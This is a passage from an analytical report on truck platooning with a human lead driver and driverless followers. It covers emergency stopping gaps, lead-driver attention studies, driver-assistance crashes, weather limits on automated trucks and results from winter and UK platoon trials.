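Every argument for a lead driver assumes that a person in one truck can protect another. Lu and colleagues write that followers "can benefit from high-level human judgment" and that the driver offers "immediate fallback capability" when something unexpected happens. But the driver can influence the second truck only through the front truck's movements or a command over the radio link, with no direct control of its brakes or steering. That is good enough for decisions that can take minutes, such as leaving the highway before a storm. In an emergency stop, the outcome depends on the gap between the trucks, the radio link and both trucks' brakes.

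### How much room a hard stop needs

Suppose both trucks are travelling at the same speed when the lead driver brakes as hard as possible. A truck that slows at a steady rate stops in a distance equal to its speed squared, divided by twice that rate. The follower needs its own stopping distance, plus whatever it covers before its brakes take hold. The gap has to absorb the difference between the two trucks:

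minimum gap = speed × delay + (speed² / 2) × (1 / follower braking − 1 / leader braking)

At 29 metres per second (65 miles an hour) on a dry road, a following truck with a delay of 0.1 seconds travels 2.9 metres before it starts to slow. If the front truck brakes at 5.0 m/s², it stops in 84.1 metres, while a follower that manages only 4.5 m/s² needs 93.4 metres, which is 9.3 metres more. Together, the delay and the weaker braking require a gap of about 12 metres. That gap would leave the trucks bumper to bumper once stopped, so a real platoon needs a larger one.

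Most of the 12 metres comes from a modest difference in brakes, which a faster radio link cannot remove. With these brakes and ENSEMBLE's 0.3-second gap, the follower would hit the front truck while going about 7 miles an hour faster than it. Putting the truck with stronger brakes behind would cut the necessary gap to less than half a metre. (The formula does not cover that case, because the trucks come closest while both are still moving.) But a truck's braking changes with its load, tyres and brake temperature, so the right order can change too.

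Some past trials left very little room between trucks. PATH, a Californian research programme, ran them three to four metres apart at 55 miles an hour, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024). At that speed, a truck travels about 2.5 metres during a 0.1-second delay. If the front truck had braked at 5.0 m/s², the follower would have had to match its braking to within about 1% at three metres, or 2.5% at four, to avoid a collision. Japan's government used a longer gap in its 2021 demonstration on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. Three trucks travelled nine metres apart at 80 kilometres an hour, according to 42how's *Japanese Truck Platooning Project for Unmanned Following of Rear Vehicles* (2021). With the delay and brakes in the example above, they would have needed just under eight metres.

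The same formula can show roughly how much each kind of failure matters. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any developer's trucks.

| Situation at 29 m/s | Delay (s) | Front truck's braking (m/s²) | Follower's braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Link lost, follower relies on radar | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 24 |
| Follower's brakes weakened | 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 39 |
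| Lead driver slows early and gently | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Front truck hits something and stops dead | 0.1 | Immediate stop | 4.5 | 96 |

### When the link or the follower fails

If the link fails and the follower's own sensors take half a second to detect braking, a follower 12 metres back must drop back about another 12 metres. That would take roughly five seconds if it slowed at 1 m/s². If the lead driver brakes hard at the moment the link fails, the follower hits the front truck while travelling about 9 miles an hour faster than it. A longer gap from the start would prevent this, but the trucks would save less fuel from travelling in each other's slipstream.

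The lead driver can help during those five seconds by avoiding hard braking, or by speeding up if the road is clear. This works only if the driver is warned promptly and nothing ahead forces a stop. In older platoons, the driver in the second truck would take over. If the following truck has no driver, its automation has to manage both the separation and the driving afterwards.

A fault in the follower can be harder for the lead driver to notice. The trucks are not physically connected, so the driver cannot feel a tug or a push when the follower's brakes are weak. In the table, reducing the follower's braking from 4.5 to 3.5 m/s² more than triples the gap it needs. The follower would have to detect the weakness itself and drop back before an emergency, because there is no time to do so during one.

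A good lead driver can make weak brakes on a following truck less dangerous by looking far ahead. A driver who spots a queue early and slows at 2.0 m/s² takes about 210 metres to stop, and a follower with weak brakes can still match that deceleration. This is the clearest way a lead driver's judgement protects another truck. Developers of stand-alone trucks want long-range sensors to provide the same early warning, so a lead driver adds safety here only if they recognise trouble sooner or more reliably than the sensors do.

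### Mistakes that the followers copy

If the lead driver does not notice a queue of traffic, they do not brake, so the follower receives no braking message. If the lead truck then hits something heavy enough to stop it almost at once, a follower 12 metres behind reaches the wreck in about 0.4 seconds, having barely slowed. Hitting a car will not stop the lead truck that abruptly, but it can still slow the truck much faster than its brakes would.

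FHWA describes automated braking as the main safety advantage of platooning, because it reduces human error and lets the trucks behind respond almost immediately to the lead truck. This benefit begins only when the lead truck brakes. Until then, the platoon is more exposed than two trucks with separate drivers, because it has no second driver who may see a queue of traffic that the first misses while looking at a phone, and both trucks can run into it.

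A late swerve is also dangerous. Suppose the lead driver notices a stopped car with one second to spare and steers around it. Allowing for the gap between the trucks and the length of a typical tractor-trailer, the follower is then about 60 metres from the car but needs 96 metres to stop. It may not detect the car until the trailer in front has moved aside. It could copy the swerve, but only if the next lane is also clear beside it.

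Automatic braking in the front truck can limit these errors, as it did when a car cut across the Peloton platoon, but it would work the same way with nobody in the cab.

### What researchers have measured in lead drivers

Leading a platoon could make a driver more careful, or it could add a second job that distracts from driving. FHWA's 2024 report does not show which, although its title suggests it might. Its four experiments studied car drivers near platoons and did not measure the workload of anyone leading one. They were a questionnaire, a laboratory test of warning signs and two driving simulator studies in which people joined, left or travelled along a highway.

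The best evidence from the road comes from *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021), which studied ten professional drivers on the motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. Each first drove the route alone, then both led and followed in a two-truck platoon. The lead driver drove by hand, while the second truck steered and controlled its own speed under its driver's supervision. The drivers wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Six drivers produced complete recordings of ordinary driving.

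These drivers spent about 90% of the time looking at the road ahead when driving alone, and about 75% when leading the platoon. When leading, they looked more at the display, which showed the distance to the truck behind, but with so few drivers this increase was not statistically significant. After the trials, one driver said that leading made them think "there is someone else with me that I have to look after."

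It is unclear whether the missing 15 percentage points made driving less safe. Castritius and colleagues note that car drivers in another study looked at the centre of the road 75% of the time during normal driving. Information about the second truck is also useful to a lead driver. But a truck at 65 miles an hour travels 58 metres in two seconds, and a driver reading a number on a screen may miss brake lights ahead.

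More worryingly, when the platoon separated, drivers looked at the display within the first two seconds in 60% to 80% of cases, and they spent about 40% of the first 20 seconds looking at it. Lead drivers did this too, although they had nothing to do. If a lost link caused the separation, the lead driver would be looking away from the road just when the follower most needed to avoid a sudden stop. Castritius and colleagues suggest showing the information on the windscreen so that drivers can keep their eyes on the road.

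The German drivers reported no more sleepiness in the platoon than alone. Their drives lasted about two hours, with interruptions, and a researcher rode in one of the trucks. One driver expected a drive of eight or nine hours to be different. The second truck also had a driver, who took over whenever the platoon separated. A lead driver with an empty truck behind might check on it more often, or might learn that checking is pointless because there is so little they can do.

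In *A Physiological Evaluation of Driver Workload in the Lead Vehicle* (2025), Japanese researchers measured how driving the lead truck affected drivers' bodies. Three professional drivers took turns leading a platoon of three trucks spaced nine metres apart on the Shin-Tomei Expressway, in sessions of 30 to 40 minutes over three days of clear weather. Their skin temperature was higher when they led than when they drove alone, but their heart-rate variability and body movement did not differ significantly.

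The researchers interpret the warmer skin as a possible sign of mental effort, but they also say that acute stress usually cools the skin and that they did not account for outside temperature or earlier fatigue. The drivers made their solo runs on the way back to the parking area after each session, so time and tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers first describe the participants as driving the lead truck by hand, but later say they were aboard only as a precaution while automation drove, which makes the result hard to apply to either job.

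Participants sat in the following vehicles in that experiment as a precaution. 42how reported that in the Japanese government's 2021 demonstration, nobody sat at the wheel of the two following trucks, but a safety officer rode in the passenger seat. Having someone on board could reassure a lead driver in a way that an empty cab would not.

In *Design of Human–Machine Interface for Truck Platooning Using Driving Simulator*, Sugimachi and Suda (2024) studied lead drivers with nobody in the trucks behind, but the trucks were simulated. Eight men licensed to drive heavy vehicles, three of whom worked in transport, led two followers at gaps of four metres. They had to overtake a slow vehicle on a straight, three-lane highway in clear weather, using camera images in place of mirrors to check that the next lane had room for the 44-metre platoon. In half of the conditions, they also had a bird's-eye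 display of the trucks and surrounding traffic.

The display made the job easier. The average rise in heart rate during a lane change fell from 2.3 beats per minute to 1.1, and drivers rated the safety check 3.6 out of 5, up from 3.1. But they also accepted less room, with the average distance to the car behind them in the new lane falling from 96 metres to 77. Some participants warned that a driver might stare at the display, and Sugimachi and Suda concluded that its convenience could make drivers less alert. Since every participant led a platoon in every trial, the experiment does not show how much harder leading is than driving one truck.

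The Alberta Motor Transport Association's *Cooperative Truck Platooning Systems Trial* (2022) might have filled some of these gaps. The researchers planned to follow pairs of drivers between Calgary and Edmonton for six months. They calculated that they needed 20 drivers but got nine, who each took part in one to five sessions over three weeks in January 2022. An instructor rode in the cab, which undermined the test of whether monotony tires drivers, since company helps people stay alert. The researchers recast the project as a proof of concept. They showed that they could track drivers' eyes and brain activity in a working truck, but did not establish how platooning affects fatigue.

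The US truck-safety regulator plans a longer simulator test. FMCSA (2025) hired Virginia Tech to study workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction around automated trucks in 17-hour sessions with commercial drivers. The agency may use the results when companies ask for relief from the limits on drivers' working hours. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency considers the safety effects of different ways of pairing people with automated trucks "unclear" and thinks the workload could rise or fall.

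None of these studies tested a lead driver on a public road with driverless trucks behind. The German results make added distraction a reasonable concern, but they come from a few people on short trips, and there is no comparable evidence for a driver at the end of a ten-hour day.

### Driving the front truck or supervising it

A lead driver who steers and brakes manually has to keep paying attention to stay in lane, but one who supervises a partly automated front truck can look away for several seconds without immediate consequence. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two fatal car crashes in 2024 that illustrate this risk. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

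In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the stopped car's driver. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too heavily on the automation. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a 45-mile-an-hour limit hit two stationary cars, killing both of their drivers. That Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered before impact.

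In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier. A following truck would face the same problem if the lead truck swerved late. Above 65 miles an hour, the Ford's adaptive cruise control also would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual did not explicitly describe this limit, so the driver might not have known about it.

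The cars did monitor their drivers, as Ford has emphasised, according to Newsday. But the system first warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. It also could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors add up short distractions over time.

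These findings apply most directly to a platoon with a Level 2 front truck, such as KargoBot's in Inner Mongolia. If the supervisor misses a stopped vehicle that the automation has also missed, nothing in the front truck prevents the crash, and the follower gets no early warning. Professional drivers on fixed freight routes may be more careful than the two Ford drivers, one of whom was drunk, and a truck could carry better sensors. Two crashes are too few to show how often supervisors fail, but they show that a legal duty to watch the road is a weak safeguard by itself.

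If the front truck has a Level 4 system and a safety operator, the automation should stop for the hazard without the operator's help. The operator is a second check, which becomes less reliable if they depend too much on the automation, but the automation can still stop the truck. Such a platoon could still be safe, but mainly because of the automation, which weakens the case for having a person there.

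A person driving the front truck by hand can still be distracted, even though over-reliance on hands-free steering is not a risk. The lead drivers in Germany had a reason to keep glancing at the display, and a monitor that flagged only long glances would miss the total time they spent looking away. A driver might also come to trust the following truck too much and stop checking the lane beside it.

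Supervising drivers can stay attentive. The German drivers who supervised in the second truck watched the road about 90% of the time, as they did when driving alone. One said he deliberately concentrated because the system was immature. That motive is likely to fade as a system improves. Castritius and colleagues also cite a simulator study in which truck drivers in a platoon became sleepier under full automation than when driving by hand, but not under partial automation.

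### Followers that judge their leader

The reliability score that followers would give their leader, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2026, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the gap:

target gap = minimum gap × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − score))

The minimum gap is the distance the follower travels in one second, or about 28 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. A perfect score keeps the follower at that distance. A score of 0.3 produces a gap of about 37.5 metres, and a score of zero would produce about 42 metres.

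In the model, the lead driver also has a level of trust in the follower, which falls when the gap is much shorter or longer than the driver expects. Li and colleagues assume that a driver who trusts the follower relaxes and drives more smoothly, which raises the follower's score for the driver. A mistake could therefore start a spiral in which the follower drops back, the driver finds it overcautious and drives worse. They suggest using a message in the front cab to explain the follower's behaviour. In their simulation of a half-second lapse, both kinds of trust recovered soon afterwards.

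That simulation calculates the follower's target gap, not the truck's movement. The target grows by about ten metres within half a second. To open that much space in half a second behind a leader at steady speed, the follower would have to average about 20 metres per second slower than the leader, which is impossible. Braking at 4.5 m/s², the follower would need about two seconds.

It is also doubtful that trust improves driving. Li and colleagues describe a trusting driver as one who monitors the automation less, and the NTSB blamed too little monitoring for two fatal crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may drive worse when relaxed, but leave this for later work.

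A wider gap would help with a late radio message or weak brakes. It would help much less if the front truck ran into a queue of traffic, since even the maximum gap of 42 metres is less than half of what the follower would need if the truck ahead stopped instantly. The score may also be high just before such a crash, because a driver who is looking at a phone or has not noticed the queue can still hold a steady speed in the middle of the lane, which the model scores highly. The scheme should work better when the driver drifts or steers erratically, because that would lower the score.

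An earlier proposal, from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Safety-Aware Human-Lead Vehicle Platooning by Proactively Reacting to Uncertain Human Behaving*, is a controller that predicts many possible ways the lead driver might speed up or slow down over the next second. It weights them by likelihood, with a heavy penalty for any that would leave the gap much too short. The prediction uses the distance between the front vehicle and the traffic ahead of it, which the front vehicle's radar can measure.

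Hu and colleagues simulated two automated vehicles behind a human-driven one, 15 metres apart, and compared their controller with one based on the assumption that the leader's current acceleration will continue. In one test, the leader sped up briefly during a sharp slowdown. The comparison controller made the followers speed up too, while the new one kept slowing them because more braking was likely. The researchers measured safety by the shortest following distance and reported a gain of 7.76% in their summary and 5.49% in their detailed results, either of which is about a metre at 15-metre spacing.

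The traffic ahead braked hard in these tests but slowed by only a few metres per second, so the tests did not include a full emergency stop. The simulated vehicles could also accelerate at up to 3 m/s², far more than a loaded truck can. More importantly, the controller's predictions assume that the driver responds to the vehicle in front, perhaps late or too strongly, whereas a driver who has fallen asleep does not respond. To stay safe in that case, the second truck would have to act on the front truck's radar data even when the driver's actions conflict with it.

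## Rain, fog, wind, snow and ice

The braking examples so far were for a dry road. On a wet or icy road, both trucks need much more room to stop. Rain and fog also hide what is ahead, and snow covers the lane markings. A lead driver can help the following truck a lot with finding the lane and somewhat with seeing ahead, but can do very little about its grip.

### Seeing through rain, fog and spray

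Automated trucks rely on cameras, lidar and radar, and weather affects each differently. According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2023), water on a camera lens blurs the image and can make bright lights look larger than they are, and ice can block the view altogether. Lidar light bounces off raindrops and snowflakes, so the truck can appear in the lidar data to be inside a cloud. Radar waves are much longer and pass through rain and fog more easily, but radar gives a coarser picture, which makes it harder to tell a stopped car from a sign beside the lane.

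Aurora's sensors have nozzles that clean each lens with washer fluid and high-pressure air. Software keeps checking how far and how clearly the sensors can see, and uses the result to determine whether the truck should slow down or stop. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes a similar cleaning system, with heating elements, on the company's driverless taxis.

In fog or dust, automated trucks' sensors may detect objects further away than a person can. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that on the route to El Paso, its combined sensors could detect objects through dense dust at twice the range of cameras. That comparison is with cameras rather than human eyes, but a difference this large would matter. On a slippery wet road, a truck travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) needs about 143 metres to brake to a stop, or 186 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If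 fog limits the view to 100 metres, the driver has to slow to about 45 mph to be able to stop in time. An automated truck that could detect a stopped car at 200 metres and react in half a second would stop from 65 mph in 157 metres.

A lead driver is more useful when visibility is poor but some signs of trouble can still be seen. An experienced driver who sees a faint row of brake lights, or several trucks leaving at the same exit, can tell that something is wrong before the cause is visible and slow the platoon. The radio message will reach the follower even if its cameras detect almost nothing, because rain and fog hardly affect radio over such a short distance.

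Spray or loose snow from the trailer ahead also makes it harder for the follower to detect vehicles cutting in, whereas a stand-alone truck can stay farther back from other trucks. A platoon can also widen its gap in the rain, but that leaves more room for cars to enter.

### Finding the lane under snow

When snow hides the lane markings, a driver can steer by wheel ruts, guardrails, roadside posts and the line of vehicles ahead. In winter driving, a lead truck could help a follower most in these conditions, because the follower can take the path the lead truck has just taken instead of having to find the lane from the road alone.

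A driverless truck following another has to steer accurately, because a standard US highway lane is 12 feet wide and a truck can be 8.5 feet wide, which leaves less than two feet on each side. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by more than that, so the truck also needs to measure the position of the trailer ahead with its own sensors, or use a corrected satellite signal.

The follower's software must also determine when to use the leader's path instead of the planned route. Locomation's follower normally kept to the planned route, but on a snow-covered highway that route may depend on markings the truck cannot see. Traffic in snow also tends to form its own lanes, which may straddle the painted ones, so a follower that kept to the mapped lane would be out of line with the other vehicles. Copying the leader's path solves this, but the planned route no longer protects the follower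 if the leader drifts onto the shoulder, a mistake that is easiest to make in these conditions.

Software may eventually find these paths without a leader. Waymo says its system can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and can draw conclusions from how other road users behave. The company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow to develop the system. But its vehicles are cars, which have more room for error within a lane than heavy trucks do.

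### How ice changes the gap

The coefficient of friction is the share of a truck's weight that its tyres can turn into braking force. Multiplying it by 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, gives the hardest braking the road allows:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × friction × 9.8)

The results below exclude reaction time and assume the brakes use all the available grip. The surfaces are rough examples, since friction varies widely on wet roads and snow.

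| Surface | Friction | From 29 m/s (65 mph) | From 19.3 m/s (43 mph) | From 14.5 m/s (32 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.6 | 71 m | 32 m | 18 m |
| Slippery wet road or packed snow | 0.3 | 143 m | 63 m | 36 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 429 m | 190 m | 107 m |

Ice lengthens the braking distance sixfold, and it can increase the gap a platoon needs by an even larger factor. Suppose the front truck can brake at 1.0 m/s² on ice and the follower at only 0.8 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are more worn. At 29 m/s, with a radio delay of 0.1 seconds, the gap formula used for dry roads gives about 108 metres, of which the delay accounts for less than three. On a dry road, where the trucks might manage 5.9 and 5.7 m/s², the same 0.2 m/s² difference would add only 2.5 metres.

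If the trucks were still 12 metres apart when the lead truck braked as hard as it could, the follower would hit its trailer about ten seconds later. The follower would be going only about 5 mph faster than the lead truck, but both would still be travelling at around 40 mph. On ice, even a light push could send either truck into a skid.

The lead driver could use those ten seconds to ease the braking to 0.8 m/s². The follower could then keep its distance, but the front truck would need 526 metres to stop instead of 421. The platoon therefore needs an extra 105 metres, either between the trucks or in front of the leader. The driver also has to know how hard the follower can brake. The follower could estimate this from small amounts of wheel slip and send the figure to the front cab, though the estimate might no longer be right when the truck reaches the next patch of ice.

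Slowing down beforehand works much better. The same two trucks need a gap of about 49 metres at 43 mph and about 28 metres at 32 mph. A careful lead driver would slow both trucks before they reached the ice, and this may be the most valuable thing a lead driver can do in winter. A speed limit in the software could do the same if the system recognised the conditions soon enough.

A warning from the front truck has limited value on ice. Suppose the leader reaches the edge of an icy stretch and instantly alerts a follower 12 metres behind. Allowing for the front truck's length, the follower is about 32 metres from the ice. If it brakes at 4.5 m/s² on the good road, it reaches the ice at about 54 mph and then needs 295 metres to stop, instead of 429 without the warning. A follower 108 metres back could stop before reaching the ice. A warning does not improve the tyres' grip, so if the whole road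 is icy, it only gives the follower more time to brake.

A warning about bad weather can also come from a vehicle with no driver. Waymo describes each of its cars as a mobile weather station that shares what it detects with the rest of the fleet in the city. A truck that received such a message ten minutes before reaching an icy bridge could slow down, take another road or stop at a depot, whereas a follower in a close platoon gets about a second of warning.

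### Skids and crosswinds

A tractor-trailer can lose control in more ways than a car because it bends in the middle. If the tractor's drive wheels lose their grip while the trailer keeps pushing, the tractor can jackknife, swinging round towards the trailer. If the trailer's wheels slide, the trailer can swing out into the next lane. Correcting either may require quick changes to that truck's own steering and braking.

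The lead driver cannot make that correction for the follower and may not see the skid begin. The follower's own stability control has to respond, and it also has to limit any braking command from the front truck to what the follower's tyres can manage. The driver can avoid provoking a skid by braking before a bend rather than in it, and by slowing down early enough that no truck needs to brake hard.

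Crosswind adds to the problem. The side of a long trailer has an area of around 45 square metres, so a 45 mph gust from the side pushes on it with very roughly 11 kilonewtons. That is about 12% of a lightly loaded 16-tonne truck's sideways grip on a dry road, but 70% on ice. For a 39-tonne truck on the same ice, it is a little under 30%. A lead driver in a heavy truck might barely notice a gust that could push a light follower out of its lane.

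A fleet could reduce this risk by putting the lighter truck in front, so that the driver is in the truck the wind affects more. But a truck's load also affects its braking, so the order that suits a crosswind may be wrong for an emergency stop. The lead driver can respond to a wind warning by slowing down or leaving an exposed road, but a dispatcher or a stand-alone truck's software can also make those changes.

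### What stand-alone trucks can now handle

Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported that weather "constrained" the company's Texas operations 40% of the time in 2025. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) repeated the figure but said that weather had "sidelined" the fleet, whereas "constrained" could also cover late departures or shortened trips. Aurora did not break the figure down by rain, wind and other conditions, so it is impossible to work out how much of the lost time better software should recover.

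Aurora has removed some of those limits. Trucking Dive reported that the company cleared its trucks for dust storms in 2025 by having them slow down and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway. Clearance for rain and heavy wind came in January 2026, a couple of weeks late. Aurora ran more than four million tests before clearing that release, according to *Aurora expands driverless truck operations across the Sun Belt* (Awan, 2026).

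The trucks still had limits in rain. Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) had predicted that once the trucks could drive in rain and heavy wind, they could handle almost all the weather observed in the Sun Belt, the band of southern states where the company operates. But in May 2026, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) listed "more severe rain" among the conditions that the next release would cover. Aurora (2026) told investors that by late July it had put new software and sensors into service on trucks with nobody behind the wheel. The new equipment includes better sensor cleaning and a lidar with a range of one kilometre, although rain and fog will shorten that range.

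In February 2026, Aurora still excluded snow and ice from driverless operation. The company said on its *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it had done some development driving during a recent winter storm in Texas, but with a safety operator aboard because such conditions were "out of scope" for driverless trucks. It also said conditions were so bad that "everybody was off the road for the majority of the time." If that is right, a human-led platoon would have moved little freight during the storm either.

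In March 2026, Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, announced that it would extend its public-road testing to the area around Ann Arbor, Michigan, to expose its trucks to snow and ice, according to FreightWaves' *Torc Robotics takes autonomous trucks into Michigan's snow and ice*. Torc plans to begin commercial service in 2027. Its vice president of engineering described the Michigan work as part of the path towards "taking a driver out of the vehicle", so the tests do not yet show that a truck can drive itself safely in winter.

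As early as October 2019, Plus.ai, now PlusAI, announced trials of automated trucks in harsh winter weather with Minnesota's transport department, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Plus.ai and MnDOT Announce Autonomous Truck Winter Driver Trials* (2019). Rain and fog are now much weaker reasons for adding a lead driver than they were in 2019, at least on Aurora's southern routes. Snow and ice remain stronger reasons, but much of the danger on ice comes from poor grip, which a lead driver does little to improve.

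### Alberta's winter platoons

The most useful road trial of winter platooning took place in January 2022 on Highway 2 between Calgary and Edmonton. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season*, by Jiang and Shahbakhti, describes 41 trips by two heavy trucks. The University of Alberta researchers set aside 28 of these trips for platoon tests. Temperatures ranged from −27 to 12 °C, and the trucks weighed 16 to 39 tonnes. They platooned only on the 234 kilometres between Airdrie and Leduc, outside the two cities.

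Both trucks had a driver and Level 2 automation, and a camera in the cab checked that the driver was paying attention. Because the second driver could take over, the trial did not test whether a driver in the lead truck can make up for having no driver in the truck behind. The Alberta fatigue study came from the same trial.

The main measure was engagement, the share of each trip's time between Airdrie and Leduc that the platooning system was on. It averaged 60.7% and reached 96.0% on one trip.

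| Road surface | Average engagement |
|---|---|
| Bare and dry | 59.9% |
| Bare and wet | 62.5% |
| Partly covered with snow | 59.0% |
| Ice or snow on the shoulder | 66.1% |

The averages are close, and the lowest figure for a dry-road trip was 4.0%, so something other than the road surface must have interrupted platooning on some days. Jiang and Shahbakhti do not break down the reasons. None of their four categories covers a road fully covered in snow or ice, where finding the lane and braking would be hardest. The results are encouraging for ploughed highways in very cold weather, but they do not show that the system could follow a lane buried under snow.

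The researchers set gaps of three to five seconds, or 87 to 145 metres at 29 m/s. The 108 metres in the icy example falls within that range, but the actual gap differed from the setting by about 0.7 seconds on average, or roughly 21 metres. The error was about 0.55 seconds on flat road and 0.8 on hills. A follower 21 metres closer than a three-second setting would be about 66 metres behind the leader, too close for the icy example.

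Cars also cut in more often when the gap was longer, 1.6 times an hour at the three-second setting and five times an hour at the five-second setting. Jiang and Shahbakhti recommend adjusting the gap to reduce cut-ins, but on a slippery road a shorter gap leaves the following truck too little room to stop. A fleet could instead slow the platoon down, which shortens the stopping distance without giving cars more room to cut in, although some impatient drivers might then overtake and do so.

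At these distances the follower gained little from the front truck's slipstream. On flat road it used 5.8% less fuel than the front truck, but this may only reflect a difference between the trucks, because the front truck also used 8.3% more fuel than the other when they drove more than a kilometre apart. On hilly road the follower used 10.7% more fuel than the front truck. If other winter platoons need similar gaps, the financial reason to run them would be saving a driver's wages, which the Alberta trial did not do.

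Jiang and Shahbakhti conclude that platooning "could be safely implemented" in these conditions. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the equipment worked much of the time with a driver in each cab. They measured engagement, gaps and fuel, but not crash risk, and they did not count near misses or times when the second driver had to prevent one. The trucks covered 22,855 kilometres in total, far too little to estimate how often a platoon would crash in winter.

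### Whether to wait or follow a person

Continuing behind a lead driver makes sense only if drivers cope well with weather that would stop the automation, and the available figures do not show whether they do. About 21% of US crashes happen in adverse weather, according to a Department of Transportation figure that Aurora cites. That figure covers all vehicles, not just trucks with professional drivers, and it is a share of crashes rather than a rate. The crash rate in adverse weather would be about 2.4 times the rate in good weather if a tenth of all driving took place in adverse weather, but lower than the good-weather rate if a quarter did.

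The crash evidence for trucks is no clearer. Lu and colleagues' review counted some skids on ice and water as driver error, so its low total for weather is unreliable. Experienced, trained drivers may still fail to slow down in rain, as the speeding car hauler in the Alabama crash shows. None of this shows that automation would do better on snow, where developers are still testing it.

How much a fleet loses by waiting out bad weather depends on the place. In Texas, a winter storm may close the roads for a day or two, and a fleet that parks its driverless trucks loses little more than its competitors do. On a northern Canadian road that stays snowy for weeks, nobody can wait for bare pavement. The argument for platoons is stronger there, but the realistic alternative is two trucks with a driver in each, rather than a parked driverless truck. Compared with that, a platoon removes the person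 who could feel the second truck start to slide.

A developer would also need to show that the driverless follower can operate in snow, where it has to handle blocked sensors, a sudden cut-in or a skid without help. If the developer won't let a truck drive alone in snow because of poor grip, putting a driver in the lead truck does not solve that problem.

Using a lead driver is more promising when a sudden squall hits in the middle of a trip. If heavy snow begins ten miles before a truck stop, a stand-alone driverless truck might have to stop on the shoulder, where approaching drivers can barely see it. A lead driver could instead take the platoon to the truck stop in 20 minutes at 30 mph. At that speed, even the two badly matched trucks in the icy example need less than 30 metres between them. A developer could test and approve the follower for slow drives to a safe stop without approving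 it for normal work in snow.

The same ability could make a fleet less cautious. A dispatcher who would have held two stand-alone trucks because of a snow forecast might send a platoon, reasoning that an experienced person is in front and the next truck stop is never far away. To keep the safety benefit, the fleet would have to apply the same departure rules to the platoon as to stand-alone trucks and accept the same delays when the forecast is bad.

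## Traffic, roadworks and emergency scenes

Forecasts often give a fleet hours to prepare for bad weather, but traffic can change after the lead truck passes a point and before the follower reaches it. At 65 mph, with trucks 21 metres long, the follower arrives about 1.1 seconds later if the gap is 12 metres and nearly four seconds later if the gap is three seconds. By then a car may have moved in between the trucks, or a police officer may have stepped into the road.

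### A car merging from a ramp

A car driver merging from an on-ramp beside a single truck can pull ahead or drop in behind. The truck can slow slightly or move over to help, whether a person or an automated system is driving it. Two trucks 12 metres apart form a barrier 54 metres long. A five-metre car that squeezes between them has about three and a half metres of space in front and behind.

If the lead driver sees a merging car early and slows to let it in ahead, the link between the trucks makes the follower slow too. This helps a car beside the lead truck, but a car beside the follower gets no extra room because the gap between the trucks stays the same. To help that car, the lead driver would have to spot it in a mirror or on a camera feed and then tell the follower to drop back. A driver may also try to pass the platoon, give up and brake beside the follower. The follower then has to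 predict, without the lead driver's help, whether the car will end up in front of it or behind.

The *HelmUK final report* (2022) from National Highways, which runs England's motorways, gives the most detailed evidence on merging. It describes a British trial of three trucks, each with a driver, that travelled 0.8 seconds apart, or 19 metres at 53 mph. The trial team assessed 60 junctions on the route and found that only 15 gave merging vehicles enough distance to join safely beside a platoon. The team then ruled out junctions with poor sight lines, complicated layouts or no hard shoulder for a failed merge, which left six. The trucks had to split up before all the other junctions, so they spent only 53.5% of their driving time in a platoon.

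The team considered letting the drivers judge each junction for themselves, but concluded that they usually couldn't decide to widen the gap early enough. A rough calculation supports this. Widening the gap from 0.8 to 2 seconds at 53 mph adds about 28 metres. A truck that slows by 2 metres per second needs 14 seconds to do that, and travels about 300 metres in that time. The third truck has to fall back twice as far. Software with a map of the ramps could start widening the gap well before the lead driver sees a car, and National Highways recommends that commercial systems do this automatically.

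The team found no added risk to other road users at the six approved junctions. It relied on video, traffic data and measures such as hard braking, because 12,000 miles of driving is far too little to compare crash rates. It also predicted that platooning would slightly worsen lane-change collisions, which make up 27.9% of fatal and serious heavy-truck collisions on major British roads.

### Cut-ins the lead driver cannot manage

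At the rates measured in Alberta's winter trial, a following truck would face 16 to 50 cut-ins in ten hours of platooning, so it has to handle them routinely without the lead driver's help.

The British system did not always respond to vehicles cutting in. In track tests, a motorcycle moved between two trucks, and the truck behind neither dropped back nor left the platoon. National Highways blamed radar that manufacturers had designed to detect cars rather than motorcycles. The team made the drivers responsible for handling every cut-in and kept the automatic response as a backup. The trial then recorded no dangerous motorcycle cut-ins on the road. The tests took place in 2019, and a modern follower with cameras and lidar should detect motorcycles better. But the team's solution relied on the driver in the following truck, so it would not work for a driverless follower.

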